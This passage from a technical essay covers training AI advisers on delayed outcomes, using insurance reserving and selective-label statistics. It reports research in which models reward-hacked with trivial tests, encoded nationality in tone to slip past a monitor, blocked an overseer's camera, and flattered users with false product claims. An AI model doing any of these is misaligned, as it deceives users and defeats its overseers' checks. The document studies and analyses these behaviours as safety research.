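- easy targets: 0.03 + 0.95 = 0.98

Ordinary training teaches the adviser to set easy targets. MONA compares only 0.08 with 0.03 at the first step, so the adviser learns to set demanding targets and then, separately, to help clients meet them.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a closely parallel experiment in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted the list. The model with ordinary training had a higher measured reward than the MONA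 model but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

Their loan experiment is closer to advice with late outcomes. The model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "right" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality every time. The reward was 1 for a "right" decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a reviewer who ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

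The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone in the second step. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4, and the swap did not affect it. Real lending records can contain similar patterns, and rewarding a model for matching them gives it an incentive to use signals that its monitor misses.

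In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could get more reward by first blocking the camera that watched the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the DeepMind team's released results and found that the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

These are small, artificial tasks, built so that cheating would be rewarded. They demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it would occur in a real adviser. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it also prevents a model from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot follow. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. A model trained with MONA can still do more than copy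 experts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the result an expert would get by taking over after that step, the trained model does at least as well as the expert.

An overseer that gives good approval may also be hard to build. The grid experiment used an overseer with perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour. When Heath replaced it with a trained classifier, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did its job only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. Heath's run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so short training could explain much of the gap.

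### Rewards that keep changing

Developers may not want to give up the information in late outcomes. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks. A reader commented that Magma would probably prefer quick training, so Alex would end up more short-sighted than the people running the company.

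Cotra disagreed. She expected the company to base the reward on information from as long after the task as possible, even if the task lasted only an hour. It would give a best-guess reward at once and edit it as results came in, so training would never have to wait. She thought this was natural because it would make the model better at long-range planning. The reader replied that such a model might come to care about outcomes months away, and that this was close to what it would need to be seriously dangerous.

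The scheme closely resembles the soft labels used in delayed-label learning, so the safety argument applies to nearly every method that feeds late outcomes back to the adviser, no matter how quickly the first label arrives.

Other participants disagreed about what the model would learn from the edits. Some worried that it would come to value the final entry in the record, and would tamper with the record if it could. Others argued that it might learn to value the things people reward, such as not harming anyone, and would then have no reason to edit its own score.

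The discussion was speculative, but one of Farquhar and colleagues' later results bears on it. They had a second, frozen model make a decision from each loan summary and used the result as the approval score. The model in training was rewarded for one step only and had no later step to prepare. It still learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone swayed the frozen model. An adviser can therefore steer clients in hidden ways without a long-term plan of its own, as long as its reward depends on what they do next. A two-step experiment cannot show whether it would also develop goals that reach months ahead.

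### Judges who are easily pleased

MONA removes the reward for influencing later results, but the model can still earn reward by impressing the overseer when it gives advice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in three advice settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses. In each, a chatbot saw a table of three options with their prices and features, while the user saw only what the chatbot revealed. A larger language model played the user, picked an option and marked which of two conversations it preferred. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons per setting and trained chatbots on them.

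They also calculated how well each choice served the user. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 scored 0.8.

As training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. In one shopping test, utility ended below zero, so users would have done better to buy nothing. One customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the options had it when none did.

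A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's account, attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the effect of the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

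Those testers had not seen any outcomes either. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding users' first reactions than against careful expert judgement.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests a way to learn from a misled judge. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the developer knows that the viewers believed the hand had grasped the ball, their praise is good evidence that grasping is desirable, though not that the robot did it. Likewise, the television buyer's high rating shows that they want 8K. The proposal is theoretical, and a developer would need a reliable model of what each judge believes.

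### Showing the judge what might happen

Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences before asking for a rating. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the simulated user buys the television, a "world model" generates what happens next, and the user then rates the chatbot.

The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot claimed. If the world model's input includes the chatbot's false claim that a television has 8K resolution, it may simulate a delighted customer, and the false claim is rewarded. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the world model's instructions. The world model can still be wrong about televisions, but its errors are the same whatever the chatbot says, so lying about the product doesn't increase the chatbot's reward.

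In a test of the result, 200 people each did a shopping task with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
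| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a very poor guide to the quality of advice. It is weaker evidence that simulation solves the problem, because the "future" was one fact from a table the researchers already had, and no such table exists for what a takeover will do to a company. Liang and colleagues expect that longer, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

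When outcomes are uncertain, luck also affects the ratings again. A judge who sees a single simulated operation in which the patient dies may rate the doctor lower, as Baron and Hershey's students did. The developer would have to show the judge many simulated outcomes, or average the ratings over them.

Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to RLHS, arguing that for future, superhuman systems it will be safer to keep foresight and find other ways to stop sycophancy, because hindsight brings back multi-step reward hacking. Their frozen-model experiment shows how this happens. Hiding the conversation from the world model removes one way for the adviser to influence the simulation, but the simulated client still has to read the advice to act on it, so the adviser can learn to push the client toward whatever the simulator scores well. They rank an overseer's own predictions among the safest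 ways to construct approval and simulated outcomes near the bottom, just above ordinary reinforcement learning.

Both teams demonstrated a failure in the other's method. The type of adviser probably determines which failure matters more. For a shopping assistant, false claims are the immediate danger, and a simulator with the right facts catches them. An adviser that manages a client's affairs over months can affect how its work looks in more ways, and its overseers will understand fewer of them.

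A simulation also depends on who is in it. Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, considers a population in which most users report outcomes accurately but a share ε will give a high score G to a manipulative answer however badly it serves them. Let W be the average benefit of the honest answer and V the benefit of the manipulative one to the accurate users. The manipulative answer earns the higher average reward when

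ε > (W − V) / (G − V)

With W = 0.70, V = 0.68 and G = 1, the threshold share of gullible users is 0.02/0.32, or about 6 percent. The threshold falls as the two answers get closer in real benefit.

Gupta proposes discarding the highest and lowest scores before averaging, which removes praise from gullible clients. This would be risky for advice that fails rarely, because it can also remove the scores of every client the advice ruined. If the developer simulates 1,000 clients and drops the top and bottom tenth, advice that fails for 20 clients and advice that fails for 100 both look perfect.

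### Weeks after the conversation

Only measurements of real people can settle whether advice that pleases them also helps them. In 2025, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group had a casual conversation. About three quarters of those who got advice later reported following it, but two to three weeks after the conversations, their well-being was no better than the control group's.

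The trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs likewise found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. In both cases, a developer without a comparison group could easily have taken clients' willingness to follow the advice as evidence that it worked. Two or three weeks may be too short for a career change to pay off, and well-being is only one thing people want from advice.

A real immediate benefit may be weak evidence of a lasting one. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative, but leaves open whether the effect lasts. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomized trial of a well-being chatbot for American students, examined whether the chatbot raised well-being or only protected students from a decline.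 Detecting protection from a decline requires a control group, because without one the chatbot would seem to have no effect.

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI but reached only 439 of them (37.1 percent) about a year later, so it had to correct statistically for dropout. The study found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but it concerned companionship rather than advice and did not assign users at random.

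The AI adviser's developer could face the same problem with surveys. Suppose 20 percent of the clients whose Q1 advice failed answer a survey after a year, compared with 39 percent of the rest. The developer would hear from 20 clients whose advice failed and 351 whose advice succeeded, and would estimate a failure rate of 5.4 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

### Using late outcomes on the judge

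A middle course is to use late outcomes to check or train the judge, but not to reward the adviser. On 1 January, the judge estimates how likely each piece of advice is to fail, given what is known that day, and the developer immediately trains the adviser on these estimates. At the end of December, the developer compares the estimates with what happened to Q1 and corrects the judge before using it again. Forecasting models trained on past events with known outcomes would be natural candidates for the judge.

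One cohort is enough for a rough check of whether the judge can tell better advice from worse. If 75 of the 500 pieces of advice that the judge considered riskier fail, and 25 of the other 500 do, the failure rates are 15 and 5 percent. The difference of 10 points is more than five times its standard error of 1.9 points, so the judge can clearly tell them apart. In a specialty with only 50 pieces of advice, the same difference would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it would not be strong evidence.

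This arrangement avoids much of the trouble with both judging advice immediately and waiting for outcomes. Training can continue before the outcomes are known, and the adviser isn't penalized for one unlucky client. If a judge falls for flattery, the developer will find out when the flattering advice fails. The arrangement also partly answers Silver and Sutton's complaint that expert ratings hold models back, because the developer can discover after a year that the experts were underrating a strategy that works.

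Training the judge on outcomes is riskier than auditing it. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who relies on a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice that a gloomy tone predicts the "right" decision and bet accordingly, without disclosing that the tone reveals nationality. A judge trained automatically on late outcomes could also come to rely on tone, and would then train the adviser to use it. In an audit, people investigate where the judge went wrong and change its criteria only for reasons they can explain. Auditing is slower and discards real patterns that nobody understands.

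Between audits, the adviser can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it can with any other surrogate. But more early failures than expected would again give some warning.

The judge's mistakes are hardest to find when they concern advice that the adviser no longer gives. If the judge underrates a certain kind of loan, training will make the adviser stop recommending it, so there will be no later outcomes to show that the judge was wrong. The developer could let the adviser recommend such loans to a few randomly chosen clients each quarter, but those clients would be worse off if the judge were right.

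## Whether past delay patterns hold for a changed model

A developer who uses past delays to predict how unfinished cases will turn out assumes that new advice fails on the same schedule as old advice. Training is meant to change the advice, and it may change the schedule too. Training only on finished cases avoids this assumption, which is the best reason to accept labels that are a year out of date. The choice between the two methods depends on how much delay patterns shift when the model changes and whether the developer would notice in time.

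The cases below are invented variations on the cohort table. They leave Q1 to Q3 unchanged, so the chain ladder still multiplies Q4's three-month count by 2.5.

### Failures that surface sooner

Suppose the newest adviser tells clients to check their accounts every month. Clients then discover problems earlier, so 60 percent of failures are visible after three months instead of 40 percent. Q4's 60 failures then imply a final total of 60 / 0.6 = 100, the same as Q1, but the chain ladder still divides by 0.4 and gives 150. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson and Cape Cod projections are closer but also too high.

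The soft labels for Q4's surviving advice are also more than twice as high as they should be, and each visible failure counts as 2.5 failures instead of 1.67. Training with these errors penalizes anything that reveals problems early, including useful advice such as telling clients to check their accounts.

### Failures that surface later

Suppose instead that the newest adviser has begun to recommend loans with very low payments in the first few months. By the end of December, only 24 pieces of Q4 advice have failed, 20 percent of the eventual 120. The chain ladder projects a total of 60, Cape Cod 85 and Bornhuetter-Ferguson 90. All three make Q4 look like the best quarter, although it will tie with Q3 for the worst.

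Training makes this worse. Let a success earn 1 and a failure 0, and compare the two kinds of advice:

| | Final failure rate | Visible at 3 months | Projected reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 10% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Low-start loans | 12% | 2.4% | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Because training rewards the adviser for postponing failures, it learns to recommend more low-start loans. If it ends up recommending only those, the projected failure rate falls from 10 to 6 percent while the true rate rises from 10 to 12 percent.

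A delay model that uses the features of each case could correct this if the finished cohorts contained enough low-start loans, but not if the newest adviser was the first to recommend them. Training also tends to produce more of these cases, because the adviser gets too much reward for advice whose delay the developer underestimates.

The error shows up eventually. The chain ladder predicts 18 more failures from Q4 by the end of March, but if half of all the failures are visible by then, 36 more will have arrived. By that time, a developer who retrains every quarter will already have trained another version on the wrong labels.

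### How insurers correct for a change of speed

Insurers' claims departments also speed up and slow down. Berquist and Sherman's 1977 paper, *Loss Reserve Adequacy Testing*, showed how to correct for this. For each year's claims, they divided the number closed so far by the total number expected. If this ratio changes from year to year among claims of the same age, the insurer is closing claims at a different speed.

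In Berquist and Sherman's car-injury example, settlement had been slowing for eight years and slowed sharply in 1976. Recent payments were therefore low for the age of the claims, and the usual factors projected too little. Berquist and Sherman recalculated the older years as if the insurer had always worked at its 1976 speed. At that speed, it would have closed 6,926 of the 1969 claims after three years. The insurer had paid $5.398 million when 6,616 claims were closed and $7.496 million when 7,192 were, so they interpolated along an exponential curve and estimated payments of $6.441 million for 6,926 closed claims.

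After these adjustments, the reserve projected from payments rose from $35.3 million to $42.5 million. A second projection, which included adjusters' estimates for open claims, fell from $43.5 million to $40.6 million after a correction for adjusters' growing caution. The gap between the two projections shrank from $8.2 million to $1.9 million. The closer agreement is reassuring, although both projections could still be wrong.

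The advice developer could do the same with a record of when clients review their plans. Suppose failures come to light through reviews, and clients had reviewed 40 percent of Q1's plans after three months but 60 percent of Q4's. Q4 at three months then corresponds to Q1 when 60 percent of its plans had been reviewed, by which time about 60 failures had been found. The factor is 100/60, which gives the correct projected total of 100 for Q4.

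This works only for changes in how fast people discover failures. Low-start loans fail later no matter how often clients check. A 1978 discussion of *Loss Reserve Adequacy Testing* raised the related problem that large and small claims can settle at different speeds. If an insurer settles its small claims faster, the share of claims closed rises but the share of money paid barely increases.

Incentives can also change the pattern. *Updating the Berquist Sherman Paper* (Sherman, 2010) describes how the American insurer GEICO nearly collapsed in 1976. GEICO judged its adjusters by comparing each final settlement with their earlier estimate of its cost. Around 1971 a new president decided that lower estimates would therefore save money, and told adjusters to record the least a claim could reasonably settle for instead of the most likely amount. Another set of slides, from the Casualty Actuarial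 Society, adds that the company's losses then appeared to develop very favourably. By the end of 1975 GEICO's reserves were about $500 million too low, as much as its entire surplus.

GEICO had changed how soon its losses became visible without reducing them, much as the low-start loans do. This is only one case, and nobody knows what would have happened under the old rule.

### Court awards that outran the factors

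Since about 2016, American liability insurers have faced a more gradual change that they call social inflation, in which more lawsuits and larger awards raise the cost of claims faster than general inflation. Cases also take longer to close; *When the Past No Longer Predicts the Future* (Pipkorn, Kline and Brown, 2026) cites an increase in the average length of medical liability lawsuits from 2.6 years for those that closed between 2017 and 2021 to 3.2 years for those that closed in 2022.

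Pipkorn and colleagues tested how quickly different methods would have noticed. For each of three kinds of insurance, they pooled the records of 20 large companies and compared "frozen" methods, which keep their original factors and expectations, with "updated" ones, which re-estimate them every year. These were the estimates of final losses on 2016 commercial car policies, as a share of premiums, after two years:

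| Estimate | Final losses |
|---|---|
| Companies' own figure | 72% |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, frozen | 73% |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, updated | 75% |
| Chain ladder | 77% |
| Companies' figure at the end of 2024 | 79% |

Updating helped almost everywhere, but many of the updated estimates were still too low. The chain ladder did well partly because pooling data from 20 companies removed most of its usual noise, an advantage that a developer with 343 failures lacks. Pipkorn and colleagues also tried projecting the upward trend in the factors forward. They think this may help, but the results differed between kinds of insurance.

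Though large in dollars, the resulting shortfalls are a small share of reserves. Milliman (2025) reports that in 2024 insurers added $7.8 billion to earlier estimates across all liability lines, or about 1.5 percent of reserves. They had added $3.7 billion in 2023, after 17 straight years of estimates that proved too high. Conning had judged the industry's reserves sufficient in its *2022 Property-Casualty Loss Reserves* (2023), explicitly assuming that claims would continue to settle at their current pace.

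For a developer, it matters more which cohorts were misestimated. In 2025, general business liability, a large insurance line, needed another $7.3 billion in reserves. According to Risk & Insurance's *Liability Insurers Face Unexpected Reserve Headwinds in Recent Years* (2026), 43.3 percent of this came from the three most recent years of claims, and only 14.1 percent from the oldest. Estimates for the newest cohorts rely most on projection, and those are also the cohorts a developer most wants to train on.

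Carrier Management (2026) lists 20 insurers in that line, and only half of them raised their estimates, while the other half lowered them. Reinsurance News reports that the rating agency AM Best has cut its initial estimate of the whole industry's shortfall at the end of 2024 by nearly $10 billion, to $9 billion, and that liability factors seem to be stabilizing.

### Purchase delays during sales promotions

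Changes are sharper in online shopping. Alibaba's Taobao held 33 sales promotions in 2022, which took up about half the year. Purchases dip before a promotion, surge during it and then return to normal, so a correction based on ordinary delays is likely to be wrong.

In *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several models on data from late May 2022 onward and tested them on one promotion day in September. For a perfectly calibrated model, the ratio of predicted to actual purchases would be 1.

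| Method | AUC | Predicted / actual purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0.793 | 0.471 |
| ES-DFM | 0.798 | 0.441 |
| DEFUSE | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| No delay correction, last two days discarded | 0.826 | 0.539 |
| Chan and colleagues' method | 0.875 | 0.990 |

Discarding the unfinished cases worked better than any of the three delay corrections. This is the most direct evidence here for training only on finished cases when conditions change. But the test covers only one day. The purchase rate also surged when the delays changed, so the test does not show how much of the error came from the delays. Discarding recent data still left the predictions at about half the true level.

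Chan and colleagues' method briefly retrains the model on the most similar days from past promotions, whose results are complete. This suits recurring events, but a new version of an adviser may have no close precedent. *DT-GOL* (2026) warns that reusing old patterns can hinder adaptation when a change is new.

### Advice that nobody follows

Advice that the client ignored never gets a label, no matter how long one waits. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. In medicine, a version of it is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper. If doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, those patients' results give a distorted picture of how accurate diagnoses are.

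Suppose half of 1,000 pieces of advice are cautious and half are bold. Clients follow 400 of the cautious pieces, of which 20 fail, and 100 of the bold ones, of which 25 fail. The failure rate among followed advice is 45/500, or 9 percent, but cautious advice is overrepresented in that group. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each failure by the chance that a client would follow that kind of advice (the Horvitz-Thompson estimator). If clients had followed all the advice, the estimated failure rate would be (20/0.8 + 25/0.2) / 1,000 = 15 percent.

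When some results are also still pending, the weights are multiplied together. If 40 percent of failures have appeared so far, each bold failure counts as 1 / (0.2 × 0.4) = 12.5 failures, which makes the estimate less stable.

The correction requires two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states for decisions such as a judge's. Among cases with the same recorded features, selection must not depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being selected. Clients break the first condition if they ignore a plan because they privately know it won't suit them.

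The second condition fails if there is one kind of advice that clients never follow. Suppose 100 of the 500 bold pieces told clients to sell their company, and no client did. The 100 bold pieces that clients followed then represent only the other 400, so the weighted total is 25 + 100 = 125 failures among 900 pieces. The remaining 100 could add from 0 to 100 failures, which puts the overall rate between 12.5 and 22.5 percent. A developer who treats all bold advice alike would still calculate 15 percent, and would see no sign that the figure depends on a guess about those 100 pieces.

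A new version of the adviser can also change which advice people follow. If it persuades twice as many clients to take the same bold advice, the failure rate among followed advice rises from 9 to 11.7 percent, even though the advice is no worse. Training only on followed advice would also reward the adviser for presenting risky plans so badly that nobody tries them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out more generally that hidden labels can make the relationship between features and outcomes appear to change.

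Repeated retraining can leave a model stuck at a worse setting than it would reach with complete data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using a simple example of a lender. Ninety percent of applicants belong to one group and 10 percent to another, and everyone would repay. The lender's model has a single setting, and raising the small group's score lowers the large group's. With complete data, the best setting treats the groups equally. But if the lender starts by slightly favouring the small group, it lends only to them and sees only their repayments, so retraining moves the setting as far in their favour as it can go.

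Their remedy is to give each unlabeled case a range of possible success rates, from l to u, and train against the worst case in that range. For a standard linear model, they prove that one round of retraining lands within a distance of

(R/γ) × average of (1 − O)(u − l)

from the model that complete labels would produce. O is 1 for a case with a label and 0 otherwise, and R and γ depend on the size of the features and the shape of the loss. For the 100 pieces about selling the company, knowing nothing makes the average 0.1. If outside evidence puts their success rate between 60 and 90 percent, it falls to 0.03. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as training with every label.

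In experiments by Prati and de Faria, the accuracy of weighted estimates depended heavily on having the right weights. They simulated a system that sees every label for the cases it approves but only a tenth of those for the cases it flags, and measured recall, the share of actual positives that the model catches. The estimate from the available labels alone was 0.43 too low. Weighting the labels using each case's true chance of being labeled cut the average error to 0.03. When that chance also depended on the true answer and the weights ignored this, the estimate was 0.23 too high.

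The model's own scores are a poor substitute for missing labels. On real card transactions with simulated gaps in the labels, using the model's scores to fill those gaps gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed frauds and false alarms) of 0.947, when the true score was 0.012. Nearly all the missing labels belonged to transactions that the model had flagged, so labels based on its scores agreed with its decisions.

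Prati and de Faria also tested delays that differed between positives and negatives. In one run, positives took 60 steps to confirm and negatives took 5, and the measured recall was 0.859 when the true recall was 0.711. That gap may be mostly chance, because the average error was almost zero across 200 runs of another simulation with similar delays and no missing labels. When some labels were also missing, Prati and de Faria's correction removed 79 percent of the error.

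There may be other evidence of how some unfollowed advice would have turned out. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) tracks market prices after a program rejects a cryptocurrency trade. These prices don't show exactly what would have happened, because the trade itself could have moved them. In neurology, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates models separately on the known outcomes and uses experts' guesses for the rest.

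### What each remedy would catch

A developer could respond to these problems in at least five ways. The table applies each to the invented cases:

| Remedy | Failures surface sooner | Failures surface later | Advice nobody follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay curve for each model version | detected after some months | detected after some months | missed |
| Comparison at equal age | mistaken for worse advice | mistaken for better advice | missed |
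| A random share of clients kept on the old model | detected if the cause is outside the model | detected if the cause is outside the model | missed |
| Paid early investigation of a random sample | detected | detected if there are warning signs | experts can only estimate |
| A cap on what unfinished cases earn | not detected | not detected, but less harmful | no effect |

The developer could fit a separate delay curve to each version, but Q4's curve has only one point so far. The developer needs a second count, at six months, to see any change in timing, and a full year to see the whole curve. Having few cohorts also makes delays look too regular. In simulations by Van Oirbeek and Verdonck, the usual measure of the pattern's steadiness was 31 percent too high on average with ten cohorts and 89 percent too high with seven.

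Comparing cohorts at the same age avoids mistaking immaturity for improvement. This mistake is still a risk for insurers. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that S&P analysts warned that the lower cost of recent medical liability claims mainly reflects their age. But the comparison is reliable only if failures take equally long to appear in each cohort. The low-start loans would look 40 percent better than Q1, with 24 early failures against 40, when they are 20 percent worse.

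Keeping some randomly chosen clients on the old model lets the developer distinguish changes in the model from changes in the world. If clients everywhere begin to report problems sooner, both versions will show about 60 failures per 1,000 after three months, and the developer will know that the new version is no worse. The groups must be large, because with only 200 clients on the old version, the developer would be trying to tell 12 failures from 8, a difference that chance could easily explain. Random assignment does not help when the new model itself causes the delay, because the new version does have fewer early failures.

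The best defence against late failures is to pay experts to examine advice that has not yet failed. At three months, 976 pieces of low-start advice have not failed. The chain ladder implies that 3.7 percent of them will, but the true figure is 9.8 percent. If experts examined 300 at random and could recognize every plan that was going to fail, they would find about 30 instead of the expected 11. If they recognized only 40 percent of them, they would find about 12, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the chain-ladder estimate was right. The developer should therefore first measure the experts' detection rate on finished cases with the results hidden. Even good experts will miss failures that have no warning signs yet.

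A small labelling budget may not be enough to detect a change in time. In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) simulated paying experts for labels that arrived late. On the dataset they report, an alarm based on those labels worked well only when they bought labels for more than a quarter of cases and the delay was under 200 steps, in a stream of 4,000. Otherwise, the alarm missed the change or went off after the model had already recovered.

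Castellani and colleagues got more from the same budget by concentrating it after a change. They bought labels at four times the usual rate for a seventh of the period and at half the usual rate for the rest. A developer knows when each new version launches, so it could start the higher rate then without waiting for an alarm. In a 13-week quarter, the higher rate would last about two weeks.

Capping the reward limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't reveal it. If the reward for unfinished cases is capped at 0.90, the average reward at three months is 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864 for ordinary advice and 0.976 × 0.90 = 0.878 for low-start loans. The false advantage of the loans shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.014. A lower cap shrinks it further, but only a cap of zero removes it, and then good and bad unfinished cases alike would get no reward. The ranking becomes correct only when the final results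 arrive and replace the capped rewards.

### An experiment on training and delay

These examples show that training could change delay patterns, but not how much it does. To measure that, a developer could make several copies of one adviser, leave one unchanged, train another on final outcomes, and train the rest for different numbers of steps on projected three-month results. The developer would then freeze all the copies, assign clients to them at random, and follow every client for the full year.

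The developer would mainly measure the share of each copy's failures that surface in the first three months. If that share fell steadily with more training on projections, but did not fall in the copy trained on final outcomes, the projections would be the likely cause. The developer should also follow clients beyond twelve months, because training on final outcomes could push failures past that cutoff.

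With 1,000 clients and about 100 failures per copy, the experiment could reliably detect a fall in the early share from 40 to 20 percent. Detecting a fall from 40 to 35 percent would take nearly 1,500 failures per copy, or about 15,000 clients.

None of the studies described so far ran this experiment, though a company may have done so privately. Bansal and colleagues perhaps came closest when they tested same-day rewards for onion orders, but they did not measure whether losses came later than before. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes tests for whether a model's predictions change outcomes, as when refusing a loan makes bankruptcy more likely, and a developer could extend these tests to the timing of outcomes.

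Researchers could run a version of the experiment in a simulator, quickly and without risk to clients. They would include some choices that postpone losses and count how many training steps the model needs to find them. That count would depend on how easy the researchers had made those choices to find, so measuring the effect in real advice would still take a year or more.

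## How much weight an unfinished result deserves

Even if delays never changed, the developer would still have to decide how much to trust Q4's first 60 failures. The insurers' methods all use the same delay pattern, but their projections range from 126 to 150 final failures because they give those 60 different weight. "Weight" has at least three meanings here, and a developer who confuses them can bias the training while trying to be careful.

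### Correction, trust and recency

| Kind of weight | What it changes | Example for Q4 at three months |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for missing events | the balance of failures and successes within a cohort | 2.5 for each failure, 0.904 for each silent case |
| Trust in an estimate | how far a projection moves from the prior toward the cohort's own results | between 0 and 1, depending on the prior |
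| Preference for recent data | how much one cohort counts compared with others | 1 for Q4 if Q3 counts 0.5 |

The first kind is the importance weight used in delayed-label learning. Using the third kind means favouring recent data, which, as Marais and Grove point out, amounts to asserting that the process is drifting.

Counting young cases less reduces the influence of their wrong labels but doesn't correct them. Suppose the developer labels every silent case a success but weights each case by its cohort's developed share, so that a Q4 case counts 0.4 and a Q1 case counts 1. Q4 then has 24 weighted failures out of 400, which is still 6 percent. Over all four cohorts, the failure rate rises from 8.6 to 9.1 percent, while the chain-ladder projections average 12 percent. If Q4 contains a new kind of advice that the model can recognize, the model will learn the 6 percent rate whatever the weight,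 because nothing else in the data will correct it. The gap between loan advice and takeover advice also stays at 9 versus 3 percent.

The shortcut is especially wrong for the failures, since it counts each one 0.4 times instead of 2.5.

Insurers give young cohorts less weight, but only after projecting their final totals. *A Note on the Generalized Cape Cod Reserving Method* (2026) defines each cohort's weight as the product of its developed share, its size and a recency factor. If the recency factor halves with each quarter back from Q4, the weights for Q4 back to Q1 are 0.4, 0.35, 0.225 and 0.125, or 36, 32, 20 and 11 percent of their sum. Averaging the projected totals of 150, 120, 110 and 100 with these weights gives 126.6, the prior that Gluck's version of Cape Cod produced earlier. Averaging the raw counts with the same weights gives about 80.

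### A formula for trust

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method gives Q4's early failures no weight when forecasting the later ones, while the chain ladder gives them full weight. A prior with a stated uncertainty allows them partial weight.

Let θ be the average number of failures Q4 would have if the developer could repeat the quarter many times. Before the quarter, the developer expects θ to be about m, with variance v, and describes this belief with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) calls the gamma a natural choice for such rates because it combines with Poisson counts in closed form. Under the Poisson assumption that failures occur independently, the number visible so far, N, has mean Fθ.

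With β = m/v and α = m²/v, the prior is proportional to θ^(α−1) × e^(−βθ), and the probability of seeing N failures is proportional to θ^N × e^(−Fθ). Their product is

θ^(α+N−1) × e^(−(β+F)θ)

which is another gamma distribution. Its mean is

(α + N) / (β + F) = Z × N/F + (1 − Z) × m, where Z = F / (F + β)

The chain-ladder projection is N/F, and Z is the weight it deserves. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) derives the usual formula for Z, which uses a number of complete years instead of F. It also shows that Bühlmann's credibility formula, which insurers calculate from variances alone, gives the same answer.

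For Q4, N is 60, F is 0.4 and m is 110. If the prior has a standard deviation of 20, then β = 110/400 = 0.275 and Z = 0.4/0.675 = 0.59. The estimate of θ is 133.7, and the projected final total is the 60 known failures plus 60 percent of that:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Z | Estimate of θ | Projected final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bornhuetter-Ferguson) | 0 | 110 | 126 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 120.7 | 132 |
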